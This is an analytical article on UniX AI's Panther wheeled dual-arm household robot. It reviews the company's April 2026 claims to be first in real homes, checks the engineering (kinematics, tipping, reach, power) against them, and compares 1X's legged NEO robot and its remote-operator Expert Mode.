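# UniX AI's Panther household robot: the April 2026 launch and the claim to be first in real homes

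## The launch and the company behind it

Panther is a full-size service robot with two arms, a torso that moves up and down, and a wheeled base. UniX AI, a robotics company in Suzhou, China, first showed it in February 2026. In April 2026 the company announced that it had begun delivering Panther around the world and that Panther was the first mass-producible humanoid robot to go into real households. Nearly everything public about the launch comes from UniX AI's own press releases and exhibitor profiles, so their exact wording matters more than usual.

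### Some terms, and why homes are hard

A humanoid robot has a human-like upper body. Makers use the word for robots on wheels as well as robots on legs, but some people reserve it for those with legs, which explains part of the disagreement over who was "first". Panther is more exactly a wheeled dual-arm robot, with two arms on a torso that sits on a motorized base.

Engineers describe how freely a robot can move by its degrees of freedom (DoF), the independent ways its joints can move. A simple hinge has one. An arm needs six to bring a gripper to a chosen point at a chosen angle, three for position and three for orientation. With more than six, the arm can reach the same pose in different ways, for instance with the elbow tucked in beside an open cupboard door. UniX AI says Panther's arms have eight each.

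A robot is autonomous during a task if no person steers it. In teleoperation, a remote operator controls the robot while watching through its cameras. Many systems mix the two, with software controlling the robot most of the time and a person occasionally intervening to correct it, reset it or take over. Viewers usually can't tell from a video which method is being used.

Imitation learning is one common way to create the software. A person demonstrates a task, often by steering the robot's own arms, while the system records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts a neural network until it produces similar movements from similar images. The method's weak point is handling conditions that differ from the demonstrations. A network that can lay one table may fail at another with different plates and lighting. Roboticists call the ability to handle such differences generalization,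 and UniX AI claims Panther has a good deal of it.

Homes are harder for a robot than factories, where operators can keep people out of the way and have the same part turn up in the same place all day. In a release of 12 April, UniX AI (2026) listed the difficulties of homes: narrow and irregular rooms, blocked paths, objects hidden behind other objects, people and pets moving about, and chores that depend on one another, so that the robot must often stop and plan again. The list is fair, although the company had an interest in making homes sound difficult, since it claimed in the same release to have mastered them.

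The length of household jobs adds to the problem. Preparing breakfast is a long-horizon task, meaning one with many dependent steps. If a robot gets each of twenty steps right 98% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish making breakfast only about two times in three.

Humanoid robots have not mastered factory work either. In January 2026, the Shenzhen robot maker UBTech estimated that its newest factory humanoid, the Walker S2, was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to *UBTech*, a short comment from MERICS, a German think tank on China.

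### UniX AI and its founder

Fengyu Yang, who goes by Fred in English, founded UniX AI in 2024. He was born in 2000 and took a bachelor's degree in computer science at the University of Michigan. In its 8 April release, UniX AI (2026) wrote that Yang had "suspended his doctoral studies" at Yale in 2024 to return to China and start the company, but in its 12 April release it wrote that he "holds a Ph.D." from Yale. Both statements could be true if he went back and finished, but neither release mentions a return. Preqin's *UniX AI*, a profile in a database for investors, lists him only as a Yale graduate, which doesn't settle whether he finished the doctorate. The discrepancy has no bearing on whether the robot works, but it suggests checking UniX AI's releases against each other before relying on any one of them.

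Yang's research joined sight and touch. UniX AI credits him with more than 15 papers at leading computer science conferences, and with leading the work on two projects: Touch and Go, a dataset that pairs vision with touch, and UniTouch, a large model for touch. The second name lives on in Panther, where UniTouch is the visuo-tactile part of the software, the part that combines camera images with signals from touch sensors. His business reasoning, as the company gives it in the 8 April release from UniX AI, is that Chinese firms have come to dominate every hardware field over the past twenty years and that embodied intelligence is next. (Embodied intelligence is the industry's phrase for AI that acts through a physical body.)

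According to Preqin, UniX AI has a parent company in Shanghai and a wholly owned subsidiary in Suzhou. It sells robots under three names: Wanda, a line of wheeled dual-arm robots; Martian, a biped; and Panther, the newest. Only Wanda 2.0 has a claimed sales record. UniX AI says it has delivered over 100 units a month since 2025 to customers in hotels, property management, retail and education. It also says it is working towards 1,000 a month and has orders worth hundreds of millions of yuan. These are the company's own figures, and they are inconsistent. Its exhibitor entry for IFA Berlin, the consumer electronics fair, says "exceeding hundreds of units" instead of "over 100".

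The one part of UniX AI's record earned in open competition comes from the first World Humanoid Robot Games, in August 2025. Its robots took first and second place in a hotel room service contest and first place in a reception contest, according to the same IFA Berlin entry. That was half a year before Panther appeared, and a contest venue is much tidier than a lived-in flat.

In a release of 2 January, UniX AI (2026) said it would show Wanda 2.0 and a new Wanda 3.0 at CES, the electronics fair in Las Vegas, and described the trip as a step towards the global market. In its April releases, the company compared Panther only with Wanda 2.0, and on 8 April it called Panther its third generation. It did not explain in those releases whether Panther replaced Wanda 3.0, was developed from it or is the same design under a new name.

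### From February to April 2026

Panther first appeared in February, in a launch that had little to do with housework. Gasgoo's *UniX AI Launches Panther Series Embodied AI Robots* (2026), an article from a news service for the Chinese car industry, describes the launch and the demonstration clips that UniX AI released with it. Several robots worked together in a kitchen, cutting, serving and cleaning. One poured wine, using a model of the liquid to predict how far the level would rise, and filled the glass without spilling. Others handled playing cards, embroidered, helped with a person's clothes and swung a golf club with both arms. Each demonstration was chosen to show one difficult feat of dexterity or control.

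In February, UniX AI planned to enter homes last. It would start with business customers, prove the robot over long periods in elderly care, commercial services and other "semi-structured" places, and then develop products with partners in each industry. General home services would follow once larger volumes had brought costs down, Gasgoo reports.

Around the end of March, UniX AI released a video of its robot in a household. On 31 March, Yang spoke at the Morgan Stanley China Summit, an investors' meeting in Shenzhen, about how embodied intelligence could become a business. Panther made tea beside him. UniX AI later described the talk as the first full disclosure of Panther's household tests.

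UniX AI announced deliveries of Panther in a release on 8 April. In the headline, the company called Panther the "first service humanoid robot to enter real household deployment". In the body, it made the much smaller claim that Panther is "one of the first humanoid robots to move toward real household deployment", and in the closing lines it described entering households as something it will still work towards. UniX AI wrote that it "has also commenced global deliveries of Panther", but did not give the number of robots or name a country or buyer. It linked the deliveries to homes, but also offered Panther to hotels, shops, security firms and universities in the same release, so a delivered Panther has not necessarily gone to a home.

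By 12 April, UniX AI had dropped its careful wording. It announced that Panther had completed "continuous multi-task validation" in real, unmodified homes, with nothing staged or scripted, on chores ranging from making beds to cooking breakfast. The company called Panther the "first mass-producible, commercially viable service humanoid robot deployed in real households" and claimed that "no comparable competitor exists". The headline used "mass-produced" where the body used "mass-producible", which means only that the robot could be made in volume. UniX AI also named rich households in the United States, Europe and the Middle East as its overseas targets.

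"Deployed" is also ambiguous. Home deployment can mean a filmed demonstration, a trial in someone's flat, or a robot that a family has paid for and kept. On 8 April UniX AI announced deliveries but named no recipients. On 12 April it announced validation, which is a trial, and did not mention Panther deliveries. The activity it described in detail on 12 April fits the first two meanings, and neither release describes a family buying and keeping the robot.

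UniX AI issued the last of its April releases around the 15th, and IPS News carried it as *From Demo to Deployment*. The company repeated its claim to be first, this time for a "mass-producible commercial service humanoid robot". A video caption places the households in Suzhou. The validation finished on the day of the Morgan Stanley summit, which puts it on 31 March, eight days before the company announced deliveries. UniX AI had also recently raised nearly 300 million yuan (over 40 million US dollars) from investors it did not name. Home services, the final stage of the February plan, were now "the starting point" from which Panther would spread to elderly care, supermarkets, security and other areas.

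The two plans can be reconciled, because a company can run trials in a few homes and sell to a few wealthy buyers long before it has a robot cheap enough for the general market. But UniX AI was plainly writing for investors too. On 12 April it reported strong interest from dollar funds after the summit, and in the mid-April release it told global investors that Panther was among the most promising opportunities of the coming decade. The claim to be first in homes grew firmer during the same two weeks.

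The trade press mostly repeated the company's claim. In an *R&D World* article published on 28 April, *UniX AI's new robot can tackle your household chores*, Rock-Torcivia (2026) attributed the claim of a "first real-home deployment" to a company announcement and described the validation in nearly the company's own words.

### After April 2026

The research firm Smart Analytics Global estimates that Chinese makers shipped more than 97 percent of the world's humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 (Cheng, *Chinese humanoid robot makers hold 97% global shipments in H1*, 2026). On 19 August, about four months after Panther's launch, Unitree, one of the two largest of these makers, became the first humanoid maker to list its shares on a mainland Chinese exchange. The World Robot Conference opened in Beijing the same day with more than 300 exhibitors (Xinhua, *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment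 show China's robot momentum*, 2026).

UniX AI itself is less well documented. Its World Robot Conference exhibitor page, *UniX AI Technology (Suzhou) Co., Ltd*, has a booth number and a company profile that doesn't mention Panther, but the page is undated and may be from an earlier year. The company's IFA Berlin entry is also undated, but UniX AI must have written it after the launch, because it repeats the April statement that Panther "has commenced global deliveries", without adding a figure.

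According to Preqin, UniX AI closed a strategic investment in August 2026 from Keli Sensing, a listed sensor maker in Ningbo. The stated aims were closer technical and industrial cooperation on humanoid robots, faster development, and large-scale delivery. Preqin's public page does not show the amount.

The filings found so far from Keli Sensing (柯力传感) do not confirm the August date, which rests on Preqin alone. Keli's annual report for 2025, *2025年年度报告* (2026), names five robotics companies that the company or its funds backed that year, including Kepler, which builds humanoid robots, and two makers of touch sensors. UniX AI is not on the list. Its absence is consistent with an investment after the report's period ended on 31 December 2025, but does not establish one. No later Keli filing that mentions UniX AI has been found.

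That silence is weak evidence against the deal. Keli marked the heading for major equity investments "not applicable" for 2025, even though it bought control of a sensor maker and backed the five robotics firms that year. It could easily have taken a modest stake in UniX AI without announcing it separately. The deal would also suit Keli's business, because Keli was looking for customers for its robot force sensors and UniX AI makes two-armed robots that rely on touch. Keli sold over 1,500 of these sensors in 2025, sent samples to more than 70 customers, and planned further investments along the robot supply chain in 2026.

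As of December 2026, no count of delivered Panthers, named household or country of delivery can be found, nor any UniX AI model newer than Panther. Preqin's company profile, which is recent enough to include the August investment, still lists the older Wanda and Martian robots as the main products. So does RBTX's *UniX AI*, a partner page on an online marketplace for robots. Directories often lag behind a product line, so their omission of Panther is weak evidence about whether anyone has received one.

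## UniX AI's case: wheels, two arms and early deployment

UniX AI wants buyers to judge a household robot by the chores it finishes, and said it was not trying to build the "most human-like robot". In its 8 April release, the company contrasted Panther with what it called the dominant approach in the industry, which combines legs with a general-purpose foundation model (one large neural network trained for many tasks).

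UniX AI argues that a household robot needs two arms and a way of bringing them to the right height, because worktops, taps, cupboards and washing machines are designed for an adult with two hands. Hardly any of the work needs legs as long as the robot stays on one floor. Wheels keep it upright without effort, and the maker can put the money and battery power this saves into the arms. A simpler robot can also start work sooner, which matters to Yang because he thinks real intelligence comes from the data that robots gather on the job.

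He made much the same case in 2025. In KrASIA's *Hotels may be the first stop for humanoid robots*, an interview from shortly after the World Humanoid Robot Games, he said UniX AI had designed its third-generation Wanda purely for work. It looked less human than the second generation and had omnidirectional wheels, a higher load capacity and better height control. Panther is similar, so it probably developed from the robot that UniX AI then called Wanda 3.0.

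Other makers have also chosen wheels over legs. SwitchBot, which makes smart-home gadgets, put its Onero H1 household robot on wheels for stability, dev.ua (2026) reported from CES in January.

### How the base moves

Panther's base has four wheels, each of which both steers and drives. This lets the base move sideways, turn on the spot and line itself up with an edge such as a worktop, according to Gasgoo.

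Three numbers describe any movement of a rigid base on a flat floor: its forward speed *u*, its speed to the left *v*, and its rate of turn *ω* (anticlockwise, in radians per second). Turning adds to the speed of each wheel in proportion to the wheel's distance from the centre. A wheel that sits *x* metres ahead of the centre and *y* metres to the left of it must therefore move

- forward at *u* − *ωy*
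- to the left at *v* + *ωx*

The control software points each wheel in the direction that these two speeds define and rolls it at the combined speed. UniX AI's releases do not give the dimensions of the base, so this example assumes that the wheels stand at the corners of a rectangle 0.6 m long and 0.5 m wide. To slide left at 0.2 m/s, all four wheels swivel through 90 degrees and roll at 0.2 m/s. To turn on the spot at one radian (57 degrees) per second, the front left wheel moves backwards at 0.25 m/s and to the left at 0.30 m/s, a combined speed of 0.39 m/s at right angles to the line between the wheel and the centre. All four wheels follow the same circle, 0.78 m across, at that speed.

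The base can also slide sideways and turn at the same time. If it slides left at 0.2 m/s while turning at half a radian per second, the front wheels roll at 0.37 m/s and the rear ones at 0.13 m/s, each at its own angle. This lets a robot move along a narrow kitchen while facing the worktop, then turn round without a three-point turn.

The wheels must swivel before the base can set off in a very different direction, which takes a moment, and they scrub against the floor if their angles are inconsistent. With the assumed dimensions, the robot could drive straight through a 75 cm doorway but could not turn round inside it.

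Wheels also save power. *China Unveils ‘Panther,’ a Household Robot That Wakes You Up, Makes Breakfast* (Ticong, 2026) notes in Panther's favour that a wheeled robot needs no energy to stay upright when standing, whereas a two-legged one must keep correcting its balance. Figures for two other robots give a rough idea of the saving. Unitree lists a legged humanoid that runs for about three hours on a 0.972 kWh battery, an average draw of some 320 watts. *Wangbao Commercial Service Robot*, an equipment listing from the Chinese university XJTLU, describes an indoor wheeled robot that runs for eight to ten hours on a battery of almost the same size, or about 100 to 120 watts. Legs don't account for the whole gap, because the Unitree robot also has to power two strong arms and a large computer. Panther has those too, so its power draw probably falls between the two.

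### Tipping, stairs and thresholds

Live Science's *This humanoid robot does all your housework for you* gives the usual safety argument for wheels, that legged robots are more likely to fall. This is a good argument when a robot is standing still or moving gently, but Panther can also raise its upper body by 80 cm, and a tall robot on a narrow base can tip.

Suppose the robot's centre of mass is at height *h* and the wheels on each side are a distance *b* from the centre line. When the base accelerates sideways at *a*, inertia tends to rotate the robot over one pair of wheels with a turning effect of *mah*, where *m* is the robot's mass. Its weight resists with *mgb*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The robot begins to tip when the two are equal:

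*a* = *gb*/*h*

The acceleration at which the robot would tip doesn't depend on its mass. With an assumed half-width of 0.25 m and a centre of mass 0.6 m above the floor, the limit is about 4.1 m/s². It drops to about 2.7 m/s² if the centre of mass rises to 0.9 m. An 80 cm lift would cause that 0.3 m rise if the moving part made up 30 kg of the 80 kg that Live Science gives as Panther's weight.

Carrying a load to one side lowers the acceleration limit further. If the raised robot holds a 12 kg load 0.7 m from its centre line and level with its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass shifts about 9 cm toward the load. The limit on that side is then about 1.7 m/s².

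The formula also covers braking, with half the length of the base in place of half its width. For the assumed base, a robot with its torso raised would tip forwards when braking at about 3.3 m/s². To stop within half a metre from 1.5 m/s, one of the two top speeds reported for Panther, it would have to brake at 2.25 m/s². Stopping in the same distance from the other reported speed, 1.89 m/s, would require about 3.6 m/s², and the robot would tip. The software can easily prevent this by lowering the torso before the robot travels or capping its speed while the torso is up. UniX AI does not explain in its releases which of these Panther does.

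BriefGlance's news article *UniX AI's Panther Robot Rolls Into Homes, But Is Society Ready?* (2026) states that Panther cannot climb stairs. The article is otherwise a weak source, but it is surely right about this because the robot moves on wheels. In a two-storey house, Panther can therefore do chores on only one floor.

Thresholds are less obvious. To push a wheel of radius *r* over a step of height *s*, the robot needs a horizontal force at the axle of

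*W*√(2*rs* − *s*²)/(*r* − *s*)

where *W* is the weight on that wheel. For a wheel with an assumed radius of 8 cm, the force is 55% of the weight for a 1 cm step and 88% for a 2 cm step. At 4 cm it is 1.7 times the weight. If an 80 kg robot carries half its weight on the front wheels, it needs about 350 newtons to push them over a 2 cm threshold, which is slightly more than the rear tyres could supply without slipping on an ordinary dry floor. Four-wheel drive helps here, since the front wheels can pull themselves up while the rear ones push.

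UniX AI gives no maximum step or slope for Panther in its releases. XJTLU lists the Wangbao's limits as a 2 cm step and a 15-degree slope, which is a reasonable first guess for an indoor base of this kind. Many door sills are that low. A thick rug can cause trouble even when its edge is low enough, because deep pile slows the wheels and a wheel that swivels on the spot can bunch up a loose rug.

### Arms and lift

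An arm needs six joints to position and orient its hand, and any extra joints let it change posture while the hand stays still. The human arm has seven degrees of freedom, which is why a person with one palm flat on a table can swing the elbow through an arc without moving the hand or the shoulder. Each of Panther's arms has eight joints, which gives it two spare degrees of freedom.

Engineers express this with a matrix called the Jacobian, which converts joint speeds into the speed and rotation of the hand. For an eight-joint arm, the matrix has six rows and eight columns, so in all but a few poses, two independent combinations of joint movement leave the hand still.

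Suppose the robot is reaching for a plate at the back of a cupboard and has to keep its elbow clear of the open door. Fixing the elbow's position uses up a seven-joint arm's only spare degree of freedom. If the only pose left would push a wrist joint past its limit, the robot must move its base or try another grasp. An eight-joint arm has a second spare degree of freedom, so it can still adjust the wrist.

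The eighth joint in each arm is less of an advantage once the rest of the robot is counted. The base adds three degrees of freedom and the lift adds one, so Panther would have 18 even with seven-joint arms. Setting the position and orientation of both hands takes 12, which would leave six to spare. With eight-joint arms, Panther has eight to spare. But rolling an 80 kg robot sideways to free an elbow is slow and disturbs whatever the other hand is doing, so the extra joints are most useful when both hands are busy in a tight space. They also add weight, cost and two more motors that can fail.

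UniX AI describes the arms as the first mass-produced ones with eight joints. They are not new with Panther, because UniX AI made the same claim for Wanda 2.0 in January. Panther's additions are in the rest of the body. It has 34 joints to Wanda 2.0's 23, though UniX AI does not list them in its releases. The arms account for 16 of the 34 and, according to Rock-Torcivia, the head for two. That leaves 16 for the lift, the waist, the grippers and perhaps the eight steering and drive motors. A more open maker would publish the breakdown. CUHK, a Hong Kong university, does so in *AI 智能雙臂操作平台*, its product sheet for a similar two-armed platform, which lists 14 degrees of freedom in the arms, four in the waist and two in the head.

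The lift may be more useful in a home than the eighth joint. Ticong gives the arms' reach as nearly a metre. This example assumes a reach of 0.9 m and shoulders that can move between 0.6 m and 1.4 m above the floor. If the shoulders were fixed at the top, the hands could not reach a sock on the floor, because they would stop 0.5 m above it. With the shoulders at the bottom, the hands could pick it up from about 0.67 m away. With the shoulders at the top, they could reach a shelf at 1.8 m. The lift lets the robot do this without bending at the waist, which would shift its weight forwards.

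Sources disagree on how much Panther can lift. In its 12 April release, UniX AI gave a "dual-arm payload capacity" of 12 kg for both arms together, while BriefGlance reports 12 kg for each arm. The company's wording is the better guide, and it implies about 6 kg per arm if they share the load evenly.

A payload figure also means little without a distance, because the strain on the shoulder grows with reach. Holding 6 kg at 0.9 m takes 53 newton-metres of torque, compared with 24 at 0.4 m, not counting the weight of the arm itself. Boston Dynamics' *Arm and gripper specifications* lists a maximum lift of 11 kg for an arm 0.98 m long, but only 5 kg for continuous lifting at 0.5 m. UniX AI gives no such second figure for Panther. The robot might be able to lift a full stockpot close to its body but not at arm's length.

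### Grippers, sensors, power and computer

Each arm ends in a two-fingered gripper, according to *Panther*, an entry in Humanoid.guide's robot directory that is labelled "not verified". UniX AI calls the grippers adaptive, meaning they adjust to the shape of what they hold. Two-fingered grippers are cheaper and sturdier than a human-like hand, and in the company's video they hold a spatula and a toilet brush. They are bad at shifting an object within the grip, though. A person can roll a pen between their fingers, but a two-fingered robot generally has to put the pen down or use its other gripper to turn it.

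Live Science reports that Panther rinses its grippers in the sink and dries them on a towel at the end of the video. This is sensible because the robot uses the same grippers to clean the toilet and cook breakfast. Humanoid.guide lists no water-protection rating for Panther.

It is also unclear whether the grippers have touch sensors. Yang told KrASIA in 2025 that his robots had none yet, because a good sensor for one finger cost 6,000 to 8,000 yuan (about 840 to 1,120 US dollars), wore out quickly and made the gripper bulkier. In its 12 April release, UniX AI said Panther had "tactile feedback" but did not describe a sensor.

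Panther's head has ordinary cameras and a depth camera, which records the distance to each point. An ultrasonic sensor helps detect obstacles such as glass, which cameras and lasers can miss. Several articles also list lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but Rock-Torcivia describes the lidar on top as an option. Neither Rock-Torcivia nor Humanoid.guide mentions a wrist camera, which Unitree's legged humanoid has. Without one, the robot may lose sight of its gripper inside a cupboard. *Home robot cooks, cleans and organizes your life* (Knutsson, 2026) reports that six microphones pick up spoken commands.

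UniX AI presents the 48-volt supply as an upgrade that gives stronger bursts of power and steadier control in fast movements. Power is voltage times current, so a burst of 960 watts needs 40 amperes at 24 volts but only 20 at 48. Halving the current cuts the heat lost in the wiring to a quarter. The 48-volt supply is a sound and common choice, also used in the Wangbao.

Panther's computer is rated at 2070 TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. Unitree gives the same figure for its legged humanoid and specifies that it applies to FP4, arithmetic on four-bit numbers, each of which can take only 16 values. Panther's figure probably counts operations the same way. If so, a neural network that needs eight-bit numbers would run at roughly half that rate or less. That is still a lot of computing for a household robot and should let Panther process camera images on board, but it doesn't measure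 how well the robot does chores.

### Published specifications

The figures in circulation come from UniX AI's releases, news articles and Humanoid.guide, and they disagree on several points.

| Feature | Figure | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 160 cm | Live Science; Humanoid.guide |
| Height | 160–175 cm | IPS News; Knutsson |
| Weight | 80 kg | Live Science |
| Weight | about 77 kg (170 lb) | Knutsson |
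| Top speed | 1.5 m/s | Humanoid.guide |
| Top speed | 1.89 m/s | Live Science |
| Runtime | 8–16 hours | UniX AI; Ticong; Humanoid.guide |
| Runtime | up to 12 hours | Live Science |
| Runtime | 6–12 hours | Knutsson |
| Payload | 12 kg, both arms together | UniX AI |
| Payload | 12 kg for each arm | BriefGlance |
| Vertical lift | 80 cm | UniX AI; Gasgoo |
| Joints | 34, with eight in each arm | UniX AI |
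| Power supply | 48 V | UniX AI; Gasgoo |
| Computer | up to 2070 TOPS | UniX AI; IPS News |

The 15 cm range in height may refer to different versions of the robot. The lift does not explain it, because the robot's height would change by 80 cm if the head rose with the upper body.

The runtimes could all be right for different workloads. For example, a 1.6 kWh battery would last 16 hours at an average of 100 watts and eight hours at 200. UniX AI does not state the battery's capacity in its releases, or how much of the 16 hours the robot spends working. For a family that wants it to cook and clean for most of the day, the lower figure is the safer assumption.

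Humanoid.guide also disagrees with UniX AI about what Panther is for. It describes the robot as an "advanced prototype" for warehouses and factories and lists logistics and manufacturing as its main markets. The directory may have misunderstood the product, but little of Panther's hardware is specific to homes. The same wheels, arms and lift would suit a stockroom, and UniX AI itself offers the robot to shops and hotels.

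### Deployment first

Panther depends on its software to become a household robot, and Yang plans to improve that software by putting robots to work early. He told KrASIA that his model is Tesla, which puts many machines into everyday use, collects data as they work and uses it to train better software. The better software should then sell more machines. He thinks data from staged sessions is inadequate because people who arrange a scene leave out the oddities of real rooms. He also said that the diversity of the data matters more than its volume.

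The consulting firm PwC supports his diagnosis. In its July white paper on China's robot industry, *2026年智能机器人产业发展白皮书* (2026), PwC identifies the difficulty of closing the data loop as the main obstacle Chinese makers face in improving their models. It also expects robots of several body types to coexist for a long time, which is mildly encouraging for wheeled robots.

But Yang told KrASIA that nobody could build a robust model without tens of thousands of robots in the field. UniX AI would need almost 17 years to deliver 20,000 at its claimed rate of about 100 a month, or 20 months at its target of 1,000 a month. Even if it had delivered 100 robots every month from January 2025, it would have had only about 1,600 in the field by the end of April 2026. By Yang's standard, the software that went into homes that spring did not yet have enough data behind it for a robust model.

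The company's timetable for homes also moved quickly. At CES on 7 January, Yang told the Chinese state broadcaster that the home was the ultimate goal and the hotel "kind of an intermediate step", because rooms differ in layout and contents (CCTV+, *USA-CES 2026/Humanoid Robots*, 2026). In February the company planned to serve businesses first, then homes once larger volumes had cut costs. By 12 April it was announcing the "home commercialization era".

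The April plan deals with only one of these two reasons for waiting, the price. UniX AI meant to sell to wealthy households abroad, which do not need a cheap robot but whose rooms still differ. Only the tests in Suzhou homes could show that Panther had overcome the problem of differing rooms. UniX AI says it completed those tests on 31 March, 12 weeks after Yang had called the problem a challenge.

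The company was more cautious on LinkedIn at about the same time. Ticong quotes it as saying that its near-term focus was "structured, repeatable home tasks where reliability matters most", and that Panther would only eventually become a true daily assistant. This is much closer to what Yang said in January than the 12 April release is, and it is a more believable account of what the robot was ready for.

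### What hotel work can teach a home robot

Yang gave KrASIA several reasons for starting in hotels. Cleaning a hotel room involves many of the same actions as cleaning a home, such as picking up bottles, taking out rubbish and making beds. Factories often restrict data collection to protect their secrets, but hotels let UniX AI use what its robots record. And because the robots often work behind a closed door, they can be slow and make mistakes without bothering anybody.

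Some of this experience should carry over. A robot that has gripped ten thousand bottles has dealt with most of the ways a bottle can slip. Months of daily work also expose weak motors and cables, which would be a problem in any building. Panther has the same kind of eight-joint arm as Wanda 2.0, and Yang told KrASIA that he builds hardware in-house partly so that data from one generation remains usable in the next.

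Hotel robots work alone behind a closed door, which is also the main weakness of hotel data for a company that wants to enter homes. They get no practice with a toddler who grabs at the gripper or a dog asleep in the way. Hotel rooms also vary little. Two hundred rooms in one chain may share a handful of floor plans and the same beds and kettles, and they contain hardly any cooking or family laundry. A hotel robot doesn't have to learn where a particular family keeps its scissors, or that the cracked mug on the desk is not rubbish.

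By Yang's own rule that diversity beats volume, Panther might learn more from a hundred homes than from a thousand hotel rooms. This is the best argument for the change of plan in April, though UniX AI did not make it in its releases. It supports putting the robot in homes to learn, with families who know that is why it is there, but it does not show that the robot is ready to sell as a finished household helper.

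Yang told CCTV+ that his robots could already do between half and two-thirds of what a hotel cleaner does. He did not say whether he was counting tasks, hours or finished rooms, and a few months earlier he had told KrASIA that the robots were slower than human staff. A hotel cleaner can finish what the robot leaves undone, but at home the owner has to do it. Yang also admitted at CES that the hall's bright lights were making Wanda less precise at pouring tea. Sunlight through a kitchen window could plausibly have the same effect.

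His most revealing example is a door at the 2025 Games. UniX AI had trained its robots to close doors 75 to 80 cm wide using both arms, but the door at the venue was a metre wide and the method failed. That night the team recorded new demonstrations with virtual-reality equipment and retrained the skill, and the next morning the robot closed the door. Retraining overnight is impressive, and Yang says deployment engineers can do this kind of work without help from algorithm specialists. But the robot still needed engineers before it could handle a wider door, and a family with an unusual door would need the same help.

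## The opposing cases: legs with remote help, and trials before sale

A robot that can't open a door in its owner's home needs someone to teach it. 1X, a Californian robotics company, sells remote human help with its two-legged household robot, NEO. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company's launch statement, told buyers they could book a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through any chore it doesn't know, "helping NEO learn while getting the job done".

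GigaAI, a robot maker in Wuhan, favors wheels, as UniX AI does, but planned to lend robots to households before selling them in shops. Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several other lines of robots, raised a deeper objection in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025). He argues that the industry is collecting the wrong data, and that more of it will not make robots good with their hands.

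### 1X's case for a light robot with legs

Unlike UniX AI, 1X chose legs for its household robot, NEO. Its earlier industrial robot, Eve, ran on wheels, as eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* (2026) notes. A walking robot can in principle climb stairs and step over the door sills that hinder a wheeled base, so one machine could serve a whole house. Stairs are the best reason for having legs, but the launch statement doesn't mention them.

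NEO weighs 30 kg, against about 80 kg for Panther, and 1X says NEO can carry 25 kg. A soft polymer lattice covers its whole body. Its motors pull on cords, which 1X calls tendons, and need much less gearing than usual. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, reports an 842 watt-hour battery that lasts about four hours. That is an average draw of about 210 watts, so NEO's low weight offsets some of the extra energy that legs use. Even so, Panther's claimed running time is at least twice as long by most accounts.

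The light gearing also helps with safety. The motor inertia felt at the fingertip grows with the square of the gear ratio. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) gives ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1 for the robot's newest hands and says 100:1 and 200:1 are common elsewhere. With the same motor, a person who bumps into a finger geared at 10:1 pushes against a hundredth of the motor inertia they would meet at 100:1. The finger gives way, and the control software can work out from the motor how hard the push was.

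Bernt Børnich, 1X's founder, also disagrees with Yang, who started in hotels, about where robots should learn. Børnich thinks the shortage of training data is easier to fix in homes than in warehouses or factories, according to *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025). He told NVIDIA's AI podcast that for robots to be careful around a pet or hold a door for an elderly person, "they have to live and learn among us".

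### How an expert session works

1X has described the arrangement in pieces, and reporters have filled in some of the rest. It goes roughly like this:

1. The owner gives NEO a list of chores and a time to do them. NEO tries the ones it knows.
2. For the others, the owner books a slot in what 1X calls Expert Mode and lists the tasks for the operator, as described in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*.
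3. The owner approves the connection. 1X says that operators must stay out of any room the owner has marked as off limits and that they see people only as blurred figures, according to Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for NEO Home Robot as Teleoperation Raises Privacy Questions*.
4. A 1X employee puts on a virtual-reality headset, looks through NEO's cameras and moves its body to do the chore.
5. The session leaves behind a demonstration for imitation learning.
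6. 1X trains its software on such demonstrations and sends the improved version to the robots. The aim, as the repair site iFixit puts it in its entry on NEO, is for the robot to do the chore by itself later on.

The software at launch was a neural network called Redwood. DroneXL (2025) reports that it has 160 million parameters, few by the standards of language models, and combines vision, touch and body movement learned from teleoperation.

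NEO probably can't learn a chore from one session. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson as saying that this kind of training typically uses hundreds of recordings of an activity lasting 10 to 30 seconds. A family that booked one session a week to load the dishwasher would need almost six years to produce 300 demonstrations, while 300 families would produce them in a week, in 300 different kitchens. The method therefore depends on pooling data from many homes, and the first buyers will benefit least.

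Some chores are off limits to NEO even when an expert operates it remotely. Børnich said at launch that it would not pick up anything hot, sharp or very heavy. That rules out most cooking, which is central to UniX AI's case for Panther. Early buyers must also accept remote operation and data collection in their homes, Particle.news reports. Børnich describes privacy as a sliding scale, with NEO working better the more data the owner shares.

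Remote help appeals to buyers because the chore gets done whether or not the software is ready. It could also help with long jobs such as the twenty-step breakfast, which a robot that can't recover from mistakes finishes only about two times in three. If a person on call could fix 95% of the failed steps, the robot would finish about 98 breakfasts in 100, and the person would have to step in during only one in three. But 1X's sessions, as described at launch, are booked in advance, so the operator can't fix a mistake that happens outside a session.

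Operators also cost money. At an assumed 20 dollars an hour, 25 hours of expert time a month would use up NEO's 499-dollar monthly subscription. 1X therefore needs the sessions to become rare. An article in The Robot Report calls homes "perhaps the worst possible environment for an early-stage robot" and urges 1X to make remote work the product instead, with cleaners operating robots in houses, hotels and care homes from miles away. The robots would be useful straight away, but customers would be paying for both a remote cleaner and a robot when they could hire a cleaner.

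### What 1X says about NEO's autonomy

At launch, 1X promised that NEO would do a few things by itself from the first day, such as opening the door to guests, fetching items and turning off the lights at night. But Fortune (2025) reported that none of the tasks NEO performed in early tests for a Wall Street Journal reporter was autonomous.

The company's claims grew in January 2026, when 1X (2026) announced a "world model", a neural network that predicts how a scene will unfold. The model takes a spoken or written request and NEO's camera view, and generates a short video of the robot carrying out the request. A second model then works out which movements would produce what the video shows. The video model was trained mostly on internet video, with some robot recordings added, so in principle its training data covers far more kitchens than any fleet of robots has recorded. A 1X researcher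 said that "you can turn any prompt into a fully autonomous robot action". 1X's demonstrations included ironing a shirt, opening a sliding door and operating a toilet seat, all without examples of those tasks in its robot data.

NEO may be able to attempt any request, but the January release gives no success rates to show how reliably it completes them. In April, eWeek still reported that people would partly control the first wave of NEOs.

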